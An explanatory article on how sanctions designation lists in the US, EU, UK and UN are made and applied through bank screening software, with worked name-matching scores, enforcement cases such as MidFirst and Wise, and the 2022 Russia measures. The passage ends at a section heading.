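# Automated sanctions screening and the power of those who control designation lists

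## What is a designation list, and what happens to someone who is on one?

A designation list is a published file of the people, companies, ships and other targets that a government or international body has placed under sanctions. The decision to add a name is called a designation, or listing. Banks and payment firms check their customers and payments against these lists, mostly with software, which is known as sanctions screening. When a name is a true match, the institution itself has to stop the dealing, without any police officer or bailiff taking part. This is the basis for the strong claim that one official decision can cut someone off from thousands of institutions within hours, without human enforcers.

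Each part of that claim could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test. The number of institutions that act depends on whose law binds them and on how many others follow a foreign list out of prudence. Whether they act "within hours" depends on data files and overnight software runs. "Without human enforcers" may mean only that the enforcers work in bank compliance departments.

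### Who can add a name

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law. It allows the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and then issue an executive order that blocks the property of a class of people, such as those who supply Russia's arms industry. The order authorizes the Treasury to decide who belongs to the class, usually in consultation with the State Department. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) makes these decisions without a judge's prior approval and publishes the names on its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN list).

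AI Analytics (2026), a publisher of public data sets, counted 38 active US sanctions programmes in June 2026. They range from Cuba and North Korea to election interference and hostage-taking, according to OpenSanctions, a database that gathers sanctions lists from around the world. A president can start or end a programme by signing an order. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how the Trump administration ended the order that had allowed sanctions over the West Bank, which removed everyone listed under it, mainly Israeli settlers. In the same year, the administration listed 15 judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, reviving a policy that the first Trump administration had begun and the Biden administration had dropped in 2021.

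The EU needs far more people to agree. The Council, made up of the 27 national governments, must first adopt a decision unanimously, so a single government can keep a name off the list. The Council then adopts a regulation, which binds every bank and person in the Union without needing national legislation. The names are listed in an annex that takes effect on publication, as OpenSanctions notes in *Sanctions designations transcribed from EU legal acts in the Official Journal*. For example, entry 1986 in a regulation of 23 April 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) is Andrey Polyakov, the director of an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The entry gives his name in Latin and Cyrillic letters, his post, date and place of birth, tax number, the reasons for listing him and the date of listing. The member states are responsible for enforcement, which *EU Sanctions List*, a commercial guide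 from Sanctions Checklist, describes as historically uneven.

In the United Kingdom, the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets one minister, the Foreign Secretary, list someone on "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement in the conduct that the regulations describe, a much lower bar than proof. On 24 February 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) added 240 entities, seven individuals and 50 ships under the Russia rules, according to its *Sanctions Notice* (2026). Sanctions are no longer only a tool of foreign policy, because the Treasury now uses them in domestic terrorism cases. Its Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) reported in its 2024–25 review that it had used this power for the first time, against a suspected financier of the New IRA, an Irish republican paramilitary group, and then against Blood and Honour, an extreme right-wing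 group.

The UN Security Council imposes sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of armed force. A committee of the Council's 15 members runs each sanctions regime and adds names by consensus. Member states must then implement the listing in their own law, and OpenSanctions describes the UN's names as the foundation of most national lists. In Washington and London, one department can add names alone, so on paper the power to list is most concentrated there.

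### How long the lists are

The size of a list depends on what is counted. AI Analytics' *OFAC Specially Designated Nationals (SDN)* puts the SDN list at about 19,680 entries, plus 30,478 aliases. OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions* held 38,569 records from the same list on 30 November 2026, because addresses and other linked items have their own records. *EU Restrictive Measures* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of about 6,000 people and entities for the EU and adds that EU sanctions have more than doubled in five years. The UK had 6,450 targets on 20 November 2026, according to OpenSanctions' *UK FCDO Sanctions List*. More than half fall under the Russia rules. Global Sanctions' *UK Parliament research library updates its Russia sanctions briefing* (2026) reports 3,450 in July, including 620 ships.

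The UN's list is by far the shortest. The *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* had 684 individuals and 193 entities in March 2025. Another 121 names connected with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes returned to the list later that year, as the British government announced in *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025). That brings the total to roughly 1,000.

The US Treasury reported 880 new listings in 2017 and over 3,000 in 2024 in *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*, and conceded that firms were spending heavily on checking low-risk matches. The pace then slowed, with CNAS counting 1,764 new people and entities in 2025. OFAC also removes names. In July 2026 it added 178 and removed 133, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), though 39 of those removed went straight onto another US list that still blocks their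 property.

None of these totals gives the number of people and companies under a freeze, because a freeze also covers companies that are not on any list. In the UK, it covers any entity in which a listed person holds more than 50% of the shares or votes, and any entity that such a person controls in practice. OFSI does not normally add together the stakes of several listed people. OFAC does, and its threshold is exactly 50%, so a company in which two listed people own 25% each and outsiders own the rest is blocked in the US but may still be able to use a bank in the UK. Ownership rules can greatly increase the number of targets. When the US Commerce Department tried a 50% rule on its own export-control list in 2025, the data firm WireScreen estimated that the number of Chinese targets could rise from about 1,300 to over 20,000, according to CNAS. The department suspended the rule within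 weeks as part of a trade deal with China.

### What a freeze forbids

OFSI's *UK financial sanctions general guidance* sets out what an asset freeze prohibits. Nobody may deal with funds or economic resources that a listed person owns, holds or controls, or make funds or resources available to that person, directly or through someone else. Taking steps to get around either ban is also prohibited. "Funds" includes cash, deposits, shares, debts and interest, and the rules also cover cryptoassets. "Economic resources" are other things that a person could turn into money, such as a house, a car or a painting. A listed person may still live in the house and drive the car, but may not sell, let or mortgage them. Paying off a listed person's debt can be an offence, since it leaves the person better off.

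The duty to freeze falls immediately on whoever holds the money. A bank that knows or has reasonable cause to suspect that it holds a listed person's funds must freeze them and report them to OFSI. It may release them only under an exception in the law or a licence, which is official permission for a particular dealing. The UK freeze binds everyone in the country, and British nationals and companies wherever they are. The EU freeze is much the same. *The Council's Restrictive Measures of 15 June 2026 Against Russia* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the Russia regimes also bar listed individuals from entering the Union. In the US, freezing is usually called "blocking". OFAC (2026) says that the assets of people on the list are blocked and that US persons generally may not deal with them.

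A freeze leaves ownership of the assets unchanged, and OFSI does not take custody of them. The £37 billion that firms had reported to OFSI as frozen by 2024–25 still belonged to the people and companies under sanctions. Confiscation, which people often confuse with a freeze, transfers ownership to the state and needs a separate legal process. But a freeze has no natural end date, so the owner may notice little practical difference between the two.

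A bank rejects a payment and returns the money to the sender when the rules forbid the transaction but no listed person has an interest in the money, as may happen with trade involving an embargoed country. If a listed person does have an interest, the bank must hold the money, and neither side of the payment gets it.

Finally, closing an account is the bank's own choice. UK Finance's *Sanctions School Year 1*, a training course from the British banking trade body, points out that holding an account for a listed person is not an offence as long as the account stays frozen. Closing the account and handing over the balance would breach the freeze. But a bank may well turn away a listed person who applies for a new account, or drop a customer whom only a foreign authority has listed. Refusing a listed person more than the law requires is usually called over-compliance, and it may account for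 a good part of the "thousands of institutions" in the claim.

### Why institutions obey

Civil liability for breaking sanctions is strict in the US, so OFAC can fine a bank or other firm that did not know it was dealing with a listed person. The UK has had a similar rule for civil fines since June 2022. Criminal prosecution requires more, such as wilfulness in the US.

British fines are modest. In the Bank of Scotland case, which the law firm DWF describes in *Understanding the 2026 UK sanctions landscape* (2026), OFSI fined the bank £160,000 for 24 payments on one listed person's account. Another law firm, Ashurst, puts the payments at £77,383.39 in total, so the fine was about twice that amount. DWF counts six OFSI enforcement actions in 2025, against ten in the previous six years, with penalties between £5,000 and £465,000. The government plans to double the maximum penalty. Even so,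 fines of this size would hardly explain why a global bank is so cautious.

For each violation of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the US Treasury can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars if that is higher. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the US and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients.

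That case depended on the use of the dollar. To make dollar payments, a bank outside the US generally needs an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account. When a firm in Turkey pays a supplier in Vietnam in dollars, the money usually passes through such accounts, which brings the payment under American law. OFAC can also threaten the foreign bank itself, and many SDN entries include a warning to this effect. The entry for RRG Engineering Technologies, a company in Hyderabad, included the words "Secondary sanctions risk" and cited Section 11 of the main Russia order until OFAC removed the company from the list. That section lets the Treasury shut a foreign bank out of correspondent accounts if the bank handles significant business for Russia's military industry. An Indian bank with no American branch therefore had a reason to refuse RRG, though no Indian law required it to.

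The effect of a designation list depends much more on whether anyone can make banks act on it than on its length or the fact that a state publishes it. OpenSanctions collects 94 sources, including a Russian register of sanctions on American citizens that contains 2,140 records. No bank in Chicago has to act on that register, and Russia has little means of forcing one to.

### Screening and suspicion

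British law forbids dealing with those on the list, but UK Finance says that screening for them is not itself a legal requirement. The financial regulator does expect firms to have systems that suit their size and risk. A small business could check the list by eye, but a large bank handles too many payments for that. UK Finance puts the number of transactions that London processes at 40 billion a year.

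Banks therefore check their customers against the lists, typically overnight, and check the names inside payment messages as the payments go through. Each check can catch what the other misses. Bacs, the British system for salaries and utility bills, carries account numbers and amounts but too little about the parties for a useful name check, so banks have to rely on customer screening to catch listed people who use it. A possible match produces an alert, and if the match is in a payment, the bank holds the money while someone investigates. Most of this work is telling apart people with the same name. OFSI gives the example of a customer who shares a name with a Syrian general on the list but is 15 years old and was born in Britain.

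Banks also run separate software over the same accounts to detect money laundering. It flags behaviour such as a student's account suddenly receiving large sums from abroad, or a string of cash deposits just under a reporting threshold. The bank has to form its own suspicion, and the usual result is a confidential report to the authorities, which may lead to nothing. In sanctions screening, the bank only has to establish whether the customer is the person on the list, because a minister or an official has already decided the rest. This gives the listing authority its leverage, but it also leaves a gap. Name checks will not catch a listed man who pays his bills through his sister's account. OFSI treats the sister as subject to the same restrictions if he directs the payments, but her name is on no list, so the bank can discover the arrangement only from the activity on the account.

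## How does a new name reach thousands of institutions, and how long does it take?

Yevgeny Grelkov, an invented example, has one account at an American bank and another with a British payment firm. An official at the US Treasury signs a decision to list him. OFAC adds his name to a data file on its website, but normally nobody calls his bank. The rest depends on how soon each institution downloads the file, compares it with its customers and payments, and has someone review the results.

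### From signature to data file

OFAC's *Sanctions List Service* website offers the SDN list in formats for both people and software. "Delta" files contain only changes, and a programming interface lets a bank's computer collect the data automatically. A large bank may fetch the files itself, but many others pay a data vendor to merge the lists of several authorities, clean up the names and supply a single feed. This saves work but adds a step between OFAC and the bank, and if a vendor is late with a new name, all its clients receive it late.

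In the EU the vendor has more to do, because a new name appears in the annex to a legal text. The Bundesverband deutscher Banken, the association of Germany's private banks, described the process in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Außenwirtschaftsgesetzes und anderer Rechtsvorschriften* (2025). Outside firms convert the text of the Official Journal into data, and each bank then does its own, sometimes complex, preparation before the name reaches the filter that checks payments, which can take up to two days in all. The association had a reason to stress the difficulty, since it was lobbying to keep a legal exemption that covered roughly that period.

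Automated downloads of a list can also fail unnoticed. In May 2024, after OFAC had moved its files to a new host, Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Alerts Users About Error Message With New Sanctions List Service* (2024) reported that automated downloads from some of the old addresses were returning errors. The new host rejected any request that did not identify the software making it. A bank that missed the error would have kept screening against an old list.

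The file feeds both the customer check and the payment filter. The filter can use the new name as soon as the bank loads it, so it should stop the next transfer that mentions Grelkov, but the customer check finds his account only when the software next checks the bank's customers. A cash withdrawal or a transfer between his own accounts may never pass through the payment filter, so the customer check is usually what freezes his money.

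A dollar transfer may also pass through banks that have no relationship with him. OFAC expects a bank to investigate its direct customers, including who owns them. But according to OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, a bank that merely passes a transfer along need not, under certain conditions, research parties who hold no account with it and do not appear on the SDN list. It is responsible, however, if it already has information showing that a blocked person is involved. Whether an intermediary bank stops a transfer therefore depends almost entirely on whether the payment message contains a listed name.

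### When do two names match?

The software has to check whether the Grelkov on the list could be a customer whose name looks slightly different. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a free service for individual users, scores the whole name against each whole name on the list, then scores the names part by part, and returns the higher score, out of 100. It uses Soundex, which turns a name into a code based on its sound, and Jaro-Winkler, which measures how many characters two names share in roughly the same places.

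The Jaro part of the calculation needs four numbers. Let *a* and *b* be the lengths of the two names, *m* the number of characters they share, and *t* half the number of shared characters that are out of order. The score is

(*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3.

Winkler's addition raises the score of names that begin alike by 0.1 × *k* × (1 − Jaro score), where *k* is the number of identical opening characters, up to four.

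Suppose OFAC lists "Yevgeny Grelkov" but the name on his passport is "Evgeni Grelkov". Counting the space, the names have 15 and 14 characters and share 13, all in the same order. The score is (13/15 + 13/14 + 1)/3, or about 0.93. There is no bonus for matching opening letters because one name begins with Y and the other with E. Compared separately, the surnames score 1 and the forenames 0.85, for a simple average of 0.92. The higher of the two results is 0.93, or 93 out of 100.

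The same calculation for two other customers of the bank shows why nobody can choose a perfect cut-off.

| Name in the bank's records | Who it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yevgeny Grelov | A different man | 99 |
| Evgeni Grelkov | The listed man, as his passport spells him | 93 |
| Zhenya Grelkov | The listed man, under a common short form of Yevgeny | 82 |

The cut-off is called the threshold, and any name that scores at or above it produces an alert. At 80, all three names produce alerts. At 90, the bank misses the short form, and at 95 it flags only the wrong man. These scores come from the textbook formula, and OFAC's own tool may give different ones. According to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021), the agency added another algorithm in January 2021 and recommended that users repeat any tests they had run on the old version.

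OFAC declines to recommend a threshold and leaves the choice to each user. Thomson Reuters says in *DPS Search Engine* that its customers usually choose 80%. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default of 0.7 and suggests 0.8 or even 0.85 for users who want few false positives. The same threshold does not suit every algorithm, and OpenSanctions advises 0.5 for one of its older ones. A single point can decide whether a name matches. In a worked example from Salv, a compliance software firm, a name scores 93 as a whole but only 64 part by part, and counts as a match because the threshold is 92.

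Other details can distinguish Grelov from Grelkov. OpenSanctions' current algorithm lowers the score if the date of birth, country or address conflicts with the list. A bank has these details for its own customers, but a payment message may carry little more than a name. Matching is also less reliable between writing systems, for example when a bank compares an Arabic or Chinese name with a Latin spelling.

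The Bank of Scotland fine arose from this kind of mismatch. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, a person whom the UK had listed in December 2020 opened an account on 6 February 2023 with a genuine British passport. Compared with the list, the passport had one changed and one extra character in the forename, no middle name and one changed character in the surname. The character changes were ordinary variations in transliterating Russian names into English, but the sanctions software raised no alert.

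The bank's separate check for people with political connections did recognise the spelling the next day, because the bank had bought a more detailed list for that purpose. A member of staff who reviewed the alert on 20 February found that the customer had been under sanctions but wrongly concluded that both the EU and the UK had removed the name, when only the EU had. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it on 24 February. In its *Sanctions enforcement update* (2026), the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, used the case to remind law firms to allow for spelling variants when they screen clients.

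### From an alert to a block

An alert does not always lead to a freeze. The bank decides how to treat the account while someone investigates, and that decision can matter more than the speed of the software.

OFAC (2002) told banks that screening is not a legal duty in the US, and it is not one in Britain either. OFAC accepted that software may need time to respond, as long as the bank finishes its analysis before completing a transaction. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) recommends that staff compare the details themselves and talk to OFAC before blocking anything, unless the match is exact or they have other information. So the agency wants banks to act quickly but also wants a person to check the match.

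A bank has 10 business days to report property it has blocked, according to OFAC. It must also report each September on all the blocked property it held on 30 June. If it blocked the wrong person's money, it can release the money itself and send OFAC a report explaining the mistake. Only the institution that blocked the property can use this procedure, so the person affected has to persuade the bank to do so.

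### MidFirst Bank

On 21 September 2020, at 12:36 p.m., OFAC listed two customers of MidFirst, a bank based in Oklahoma, under its sanctions on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to OFAC (2022), MidFirst processed five transactions for them, worth $604,000, between 2:00 and 5:48 that afternoon. Over the next two weeks it processed another 29, worth $9,879.02. On 5 October, the vendor that screened MidFirst's customers reported the matches, and the bank blocked the accounts.

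The vendor had been doing what the contract required. Every day, it screened new customers and existing ones whose details, such as a name or address, had changed. It screened the whole customer base only once a month. MidFirst believed the daily run covered everybody. The bank's own check was also monthly and ran on the same day as the vendor's monthly screening.

OFAC did not fine MidFirst but issued a formal finding that the bank had broken the rules, noting that the bank had cooperated and had received no penalty in the previous five years. The harm was smaller than the total suggests, because $400,000 of the first afternoon's money was two transfers between one listed person's own accounts at the bank. But OFAC counted even that afternoon's payments as violations, and pointed out that leaving the accounts open could have helped the owners move their assets out of reach.

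Daily screening would have made much less difference than the 14-day delay suggests. If MidFirst had screened every customer that night, it would have prevented up to 29 later payments, totaling under $10,000. The other 98% of the money had already moved. To stop the first payment, the bank would have needed to fetch the new names, find the accounts and block them within 84 minutes. When a customer reacts quickly, or happens to make a large payment that day, the first few hours matter far more than the following two weeks.

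### Adding up the delays

A new name must wait for the next check of the whole customer base. If names are equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks, the average wait is half the interval and the longest is the full interval. Monthly screening gives an average wait of about 15 days and a maximum of about 30, while daily screening gives an average of 12 hours and a maximum of 24. MidFirst's 14 days were therefore normal for the contract it had signed.

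Authorities tend to publish new names during working hours, and banks tend to run their checks at night. If a bank runs its checks at 2 a.m., it will not check for a name that OFAC publishes at 12:36 p.m. until more than 13 hours later.

The remaining delays come on top. If *p* is the time from the signature to a usable file, *v* the time the vendor and the bank need to load it, and *r* the time until someone acts on the alert, the average time to block is

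*p* + *v* + *T*/2 + *r*.

OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023), about the British payment firm Wise, gives clock times for most of these steps. The case involved a company owned or controlled by a newly listed person, who held a debit card for the company's account.

| Time in 2022 | Event | Time since listing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June, 11:05 a.m. | OFSI adds the person to its list | 0 |
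| 30 June, 12:59 a.m. | Wise's data vendor adds the name | 13 h 54 min |
| 30 June, 4:20 a.m. | Wise's software raises an alert and stops transfers, but the card still works | 17 h 15 min |
| 30 June, 7:25 a.m. | An employee of the company withdraws £250 with the card | 20 h 20 min |
| 1 July, 5:24 a.m. | A reviewer decides that the match is probably genuine and passes it to specialists | 42 h 19 min |
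| 4 July, 11:02 a.m. | Wise blocks the card | 119 h 57 min |

Data handling and software took about 17 of the 120 hours. Staff handling accounted for the rest, including a weekend when the specialist team did not work. Wise suspended transfers as soon as the alert appeared, so blocking those took only the 17 hours. It deliberately left cards working because most alerts were false and it did not want to cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

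Wise has since started blocking cards as well as the account on any possible match, and its specialists now work weekends. Blocking both removes *r* from the formula for a listed person, but the delay falls on innocent customers with similar names, who cannot use their accounts or cards until a reviewer clears the alert.

According to the law firm Duane Morris' *OFSI issues Disclosure Notice for bank*, OFSI warned Vanquis, a British bank, that it was about to list one of the bank's customers, but didn't give the name. Even with this warning, the bank took eight days to confirm a possible match that its system had flagged a day after the listing. Meanwhile the customer withdrew £200 and made a purchase of £8.99. In *Publication of a Report* (2025), OFSI found that the bank had breached counter-terrorism rules by delaying the restriction of the account. In a bulletin on the case, it told firms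 of every size to make sure their systems let them act swiftly.

Authorities publish timelines like these when something has gone wrong, so the timelines don't show a typical delay, but they supply realistic values for the formula. If a bank gets its data 14 hours after publication, as Wise did, screens every customer once a day at a fixed time and blocks accounts on an alert, it takes about 26 hours on average to block a newly listed customer. If it waits a day for a reviewer before blocking, the average rises to about 50 hours. With monthly screening, the average is more than two weeks with or without the review. Getting below a few hours requires a vendor that updates at once, screening that starts when the new file arrives, and a policy of blocking accounts before anyone reviews the alert.

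### Rules that shorten the delay

American law gives banks no grace period, as the MidFirst case showed, but OFAC lets each bank decide how often to screen according to its own risk. A small bank can therefore lawfully screen once a month and still be liable for any prohibited transactions it processes between screenings.

The EU has gone further and prescribed the schedule itself. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) added Article 5d to the EU's rules on euro payments. The article covers banks and other payment firms that offer instant transfers, which must reach the recipient within 10 seconds at any hour. Since 9 January 2025, these firms have had to check all their customers at least once every calendar day, and immediately after a new EU asset freeze takes effect or an existing one changes. In the formula, the daily check caps *T* at one day, and the immediate check is meant to bring the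 wait close to zero. Member states must set maximum fines of at least 10% of annual turnover for firms and at least €5 million for individuals.

The same article also bars both banks from screening the payer or the recipient against the EU's asset-freeze list while an instant transfer is under way. Lawmakers banned this check because payment filters flagged very many transfers, most of them wrongly, and banks rejected the payments since nobody could review an alert in 10 seconds. The new system works only if every bank knows its own customers. If Grelkov's bank in one member state fails to find him, the bank receiving his money in another is no longer allowed to catch him by checking his name against the EU list.

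How much this changes is uncertain, because Article 5d covers only EU freezes. Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* notes that European firms often need to screen against American, British and national lists as well, and may have to keep filtering transfers to do so. The law firm expects this to weaken the rule's effect. Banks must now report to their regulators what share of payments they reject because of EU freezes, and the European Commission must report by October 2028 on how well the article works.

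Germany has removed a protection for people who were slow to learn of a new ban. Under the old paragraph 18(11) of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, courts could not punish someone who broke a new EU sanctions rule without knowing about it, if the breach happened before the end of the second working day after publication. For a listing published on a Monday, this exemption, often called a grace period, lasted until the end of Wednesday. The freeze itself applied from the start, and the exemption only protected bank staff and others from criminal punishment.

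The new law confirms the change. The *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), published in the federal law gazette on 5 February and in force from the next day, removes the two working days and replaces paragraph 18(11) with an exemption for humanitarian aid. *Gesetzgeber verschärft Außenwirtschaftsstrafrecht* (Zumwinkel, Gans and Lutz, 2026), an article on the blog of the accounting firm PwC, also notes the removal. Making funds available to a listed person in breach of an EU ban now carries between three months and five years in prison, and a company can face a fine of up to €40 million.

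The government had argued that EU law no longer allowed the exemption. The banking association disagreed and commissioned a legal opinion from the law professor Kilian Wegner. Its practical objection was that the threat of prison cannot make data move faster than the technology allows. Staff would now have to rely on a general defence for people who could not have avoided a mistake about the law, and banks might respond by withdrawing from risky countries. The objection is fair with regard to the vendor's conversion work, but banks can pay for a faster feed or screen more often, and they now have a stronger reason to do so.

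The German law also covers the period between a UN listing and its adoption into European law. For listings under 21 specified resolutions, including those on al-Qaeda and North Korea, paragraph 5a forbids dealings with the listed person's money as soon as the Security Council announces the listing in an online press release. For these names *p* is close to zero, though software can process a data file more easily than a press release.

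Britain used to publish two overlapping sanctions lists, one from the Foreign Office covering all types of sanctions and one from OFSI covering only financial ones. The Foreign Office's UK Sanctions List became the only one at 9 a.m. on 28 January 2026, as the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026* explains. It comes in seven formats, each at a web address that stays the same after every update, so a bank's software can always find the latest version. New names no longer receive an OFSI reference number. The old OFSI list remains online for reference but is no longer updated, so software that still reads it could run every night without an error and miss everyone listed since the switch.

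### How many institutions a listing reaches

A full count would include estate agents, art dealers and law firms, since a freeze binds them too. The claim about "thousands of institutions" is easier to test with banks and payment firms. The size of each sector allows only a rough estimate.

An American listing binds between 8,000 and 9,000 banks and credit unions in the US, as well as money transmitters, brokers and insurers. It can also reach foreign firms in some circumstances, and OFAC revised its guidance in August 2024 to give examples, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OFAC updates FAQs on sanctions* (2024). An EU listing binds about 5,000 banks and perhaps another 1,000 payment and electronic-money firms. A British listing probably binds between 1,500 and 2,000 firms, counting only banks, building societies, credit unions and payment firms.

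According to the German banking association, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has always held that an EU freeze covers only assets within the EU and does not extend to German banks' foreign branches. The association also worried that such a branch could be penalized for applying EU sanctions in a country such as China, where local law may forbid it.

The number of institutions that follow a foreign list by choice is much harder to estimate. Swift, the network that carries most international payment messages, connects more than 11,000 institutions. If between a third and a half of them are in the US, the EU or the UK, roughly 5,500 to 7,300 are elsewhere. Most have some reason to screen against the SDN list, because they handle dollars or deal with banks that do. Adding the 7,500 to 8,000 European and British firms that American law does not bind directly gives an upper limit of about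 13,000 to 15,000 institutions that screen for an American listing by choice. The real number must be lower, because some small savings banks and payment firms never handle dollars.

A reasonable guess is that a European or British listing reaches a few thousand institutions. Large international banks usually buy all the major lists together from one vendor, so they receive the new name even if their own country has not listed it. A regional bank in Indonesia has less reason to screen against EU or British lists, because it has less to fear from those authorities than from losing its dollar account in New York.

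These totals count the institutions that could recognise Grelkov's name. Only the two that hold his money have to find him in their customer records. The others need to act only if he applies for an account or appears in a payment, and they can check him then, so the delay before their next customer run hardly matters.

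## How fast and how complete was the cut-off in the 2022 Russia designations?

On 21 February 2022 Vladimir Putin recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states, and three days later Russia invaded the country. The US, the EU and the UK responded with sanctions that they had spent months preparing. In a talk that September, summarised in UK Finance's *Sanctions Briefing*, OFSI director Giles Thomson said that the sanctions on Iran and North Korea did not come close in scale. The main targets were famous and banks had watched the crisis build since December, so a cut-off "within hours" should have been possible here if it was possible anywhere.

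### Three different levers

Governments used three separate tools against Russia in 2022, and only one of them depends on screening. News reports often grouped all three together as "cutting Russia off".

Listing a name is the tool described so far, and it sends every institution that the law binds to search its own records.

On 28 February the US prohibited Americans from taking part in any transaction with the Central Bank of Russia, the country's National Wealth Fund or its finance ministry, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022). An order against a central bank works differently because the institutions holding its foreign reserves don't have to search their customer files. These are a small number of other central banks, securities depositories and large commercial banks, and they know exactly whose money they hold.

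The EU disconnects a bank from Swift by ordering a single company to stop serving it. Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium that holds no money for the banks that use it, then switches off the bank's access, and other banks do not need to screen for anything. The disconnected bank's assets are frozen only if an authority has also listed it, and it can still send payment instructions by slower routes.

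The US and the UK froze the assets of VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, on 24 February. The EU barred Swift from serving VTB starting 12 March but did not freeze its assets until 8 April. For almost four weeks, a German bank could lawfully pay VTB without being able to send it a Swift message.

### The timeline

| Date (2022) | Decision | Legal effect | Wind-down period or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
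| 22 February | US lists VEB and Promsvyazbank | Same day | VEB until 24 March; none for Promsvyazbank |
| 22 February | UK lists five banks and three businessmen | Same day | Only under an OFSI licence |
| 23 February | EU lists VEB, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya and 336 members of parliament | Same day | National authorities could release money to close down the banks' business until 24 August |
| 24 February | US lists VTB, Otkritie, Sovcombank and Novikombank | Same day | Until 26 March; none for Novikombank |
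| 24 February | US orders its banks to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts | 26 March | The 30 days before the ban |
| 24 February | UK lists VTB | Same day | Until 27 March |
| 25 February | US and EU list Putin | Same day | None |
| 28 February | US and EU ban transactions with Russia's central bank, two days after announcing the plan | Same day | US licence for energy-related dealings |
| 1 March | UK bars Sberbank from clearing payments in sterling | Same day | Until 31 March; energy payments until 24 June |
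| 1 March | EU orders Swift to drop seven banks, three days after the allies announced the plan | 12 March | Ten days from publication |
| 10 March | UK lists Roman Abramovich and six others | Same day | Licence for Chelsea Football Club |
| 15 March | UK lists 369 names under its new urgent procedure | Same day | Listings lapse after 56 days unless a minister certifies them |

### Banks: frozen at once, wound down over a month

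The American bank listings began with VEB, the state development bank, and Promsvyazbank, which finances the defence industry. OFAC listed 42 of their subsidiaries at the same time, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *OFAC Implements Additional Sanctions on Russia's Financial Sector and Individuals* (2022). At 1:43 p.m. the same day, OFAC's director signed a licence allowing the winding down of business with VEB.

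On the same day, the UK designated Bank Rossiya, Promsvyazbank and three smaller banks active in Crimea. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022) required firms to check for accounts, freeze them and report what they found, with no grace period. Even a same-day listing can be incomplete, however. Two days later OFSI added two more names for one of the five, IS Bank, including a transliteration of its full Russian name, "Industrialny Sberegatelny Bank". Until then, software that could not read the Cyrillic version might have let through a payment that used the transliterated name.

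On 24 February the US went much further, blocking VTB, which held nearly 20% of Russian banking assets, along with Otkritie, Sovcombank and Novikombank. The U.S. Treasury (2022) announced that VTB's assets in American institutions would be "instantly frozen". But three of the four banks received a 30-day wind-down period, which looks like a contradiction.

The freeze took effect on the first day, and the 30-day wind-down licence allowed time to end existing contracts without releasing the frozen money. OFAC explained in *Is there a wind-down period for transactions involving the Russian financial institutions* that an American bank could use the 30 days to collect a loan from VTB or close VTB's correspondent account. The bank could not take money out of a blocked account, and it had to keep the balance frozen when it closed the correspondent account. It also could not go on processing VTB's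 ordinary payments unless another licence covered them.

A separate licence weakened the freeze for the same 30 days by letting American banks reject prohibited payments involving certain blocked Russian banks instead of holding the money. A company that sent dollars through New York to an account at VTB could therefore get them back. Promsvyazbank and Novikombank, the two banks closest to the defence industry, got no general wind-down licence.

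The biggest gap was Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, with about a third of the country's banking assets. In February the US ordered American banks to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts by 26 March and to reject its payments after that, which stops dollar payments but does not freeze any money. The UK took a similar step on 1 March. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022) described Sberbank as barred from sterling clearing but "not subject to an asset freeze". Neither government froze its assets until 6 April.

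The Treasury announced on 24 February that its actions targeted nearly 80% of all Russian banking assets, but that figure combines measures of very different strength. VTB lost access to its assets in the US, while Sberbank had a month's notice before its restrictions took effect. Gazprombank, Alfa-Bank and the Russian Agricultural Bank, ranked third, fourth and fifth, faced only limits on raising new money from Americans. OFAC applied those limits only to debt and shares issued from 26 March. Customers of these three banks could still send and receive dollars.

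The main reason was that European countries still bought Russian oil and gas and had to pay for them through some bank. OFAC licensed energy-related payments with the blocked banks VTB, Otkritie and Sovcombank until 24 June, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *U.S. Imposes Further OFAC Sanctions Related to Russia and Belarus* (2022) notes. The British licence for Sberbank's energy payments ran to the same date.

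Depositors began withdrawing money before any of these deadlines. On 28 February, almost four weeks before the American ban on Sberbank took effect, US officials cited reports of a run on its European business. Companies also left Russia before any rule required it, which UK Finance (2023) calls "self-sanctioning". Some of the speed of the cut-off came from fear of further legal restrictions.

### Individuals and the British delay

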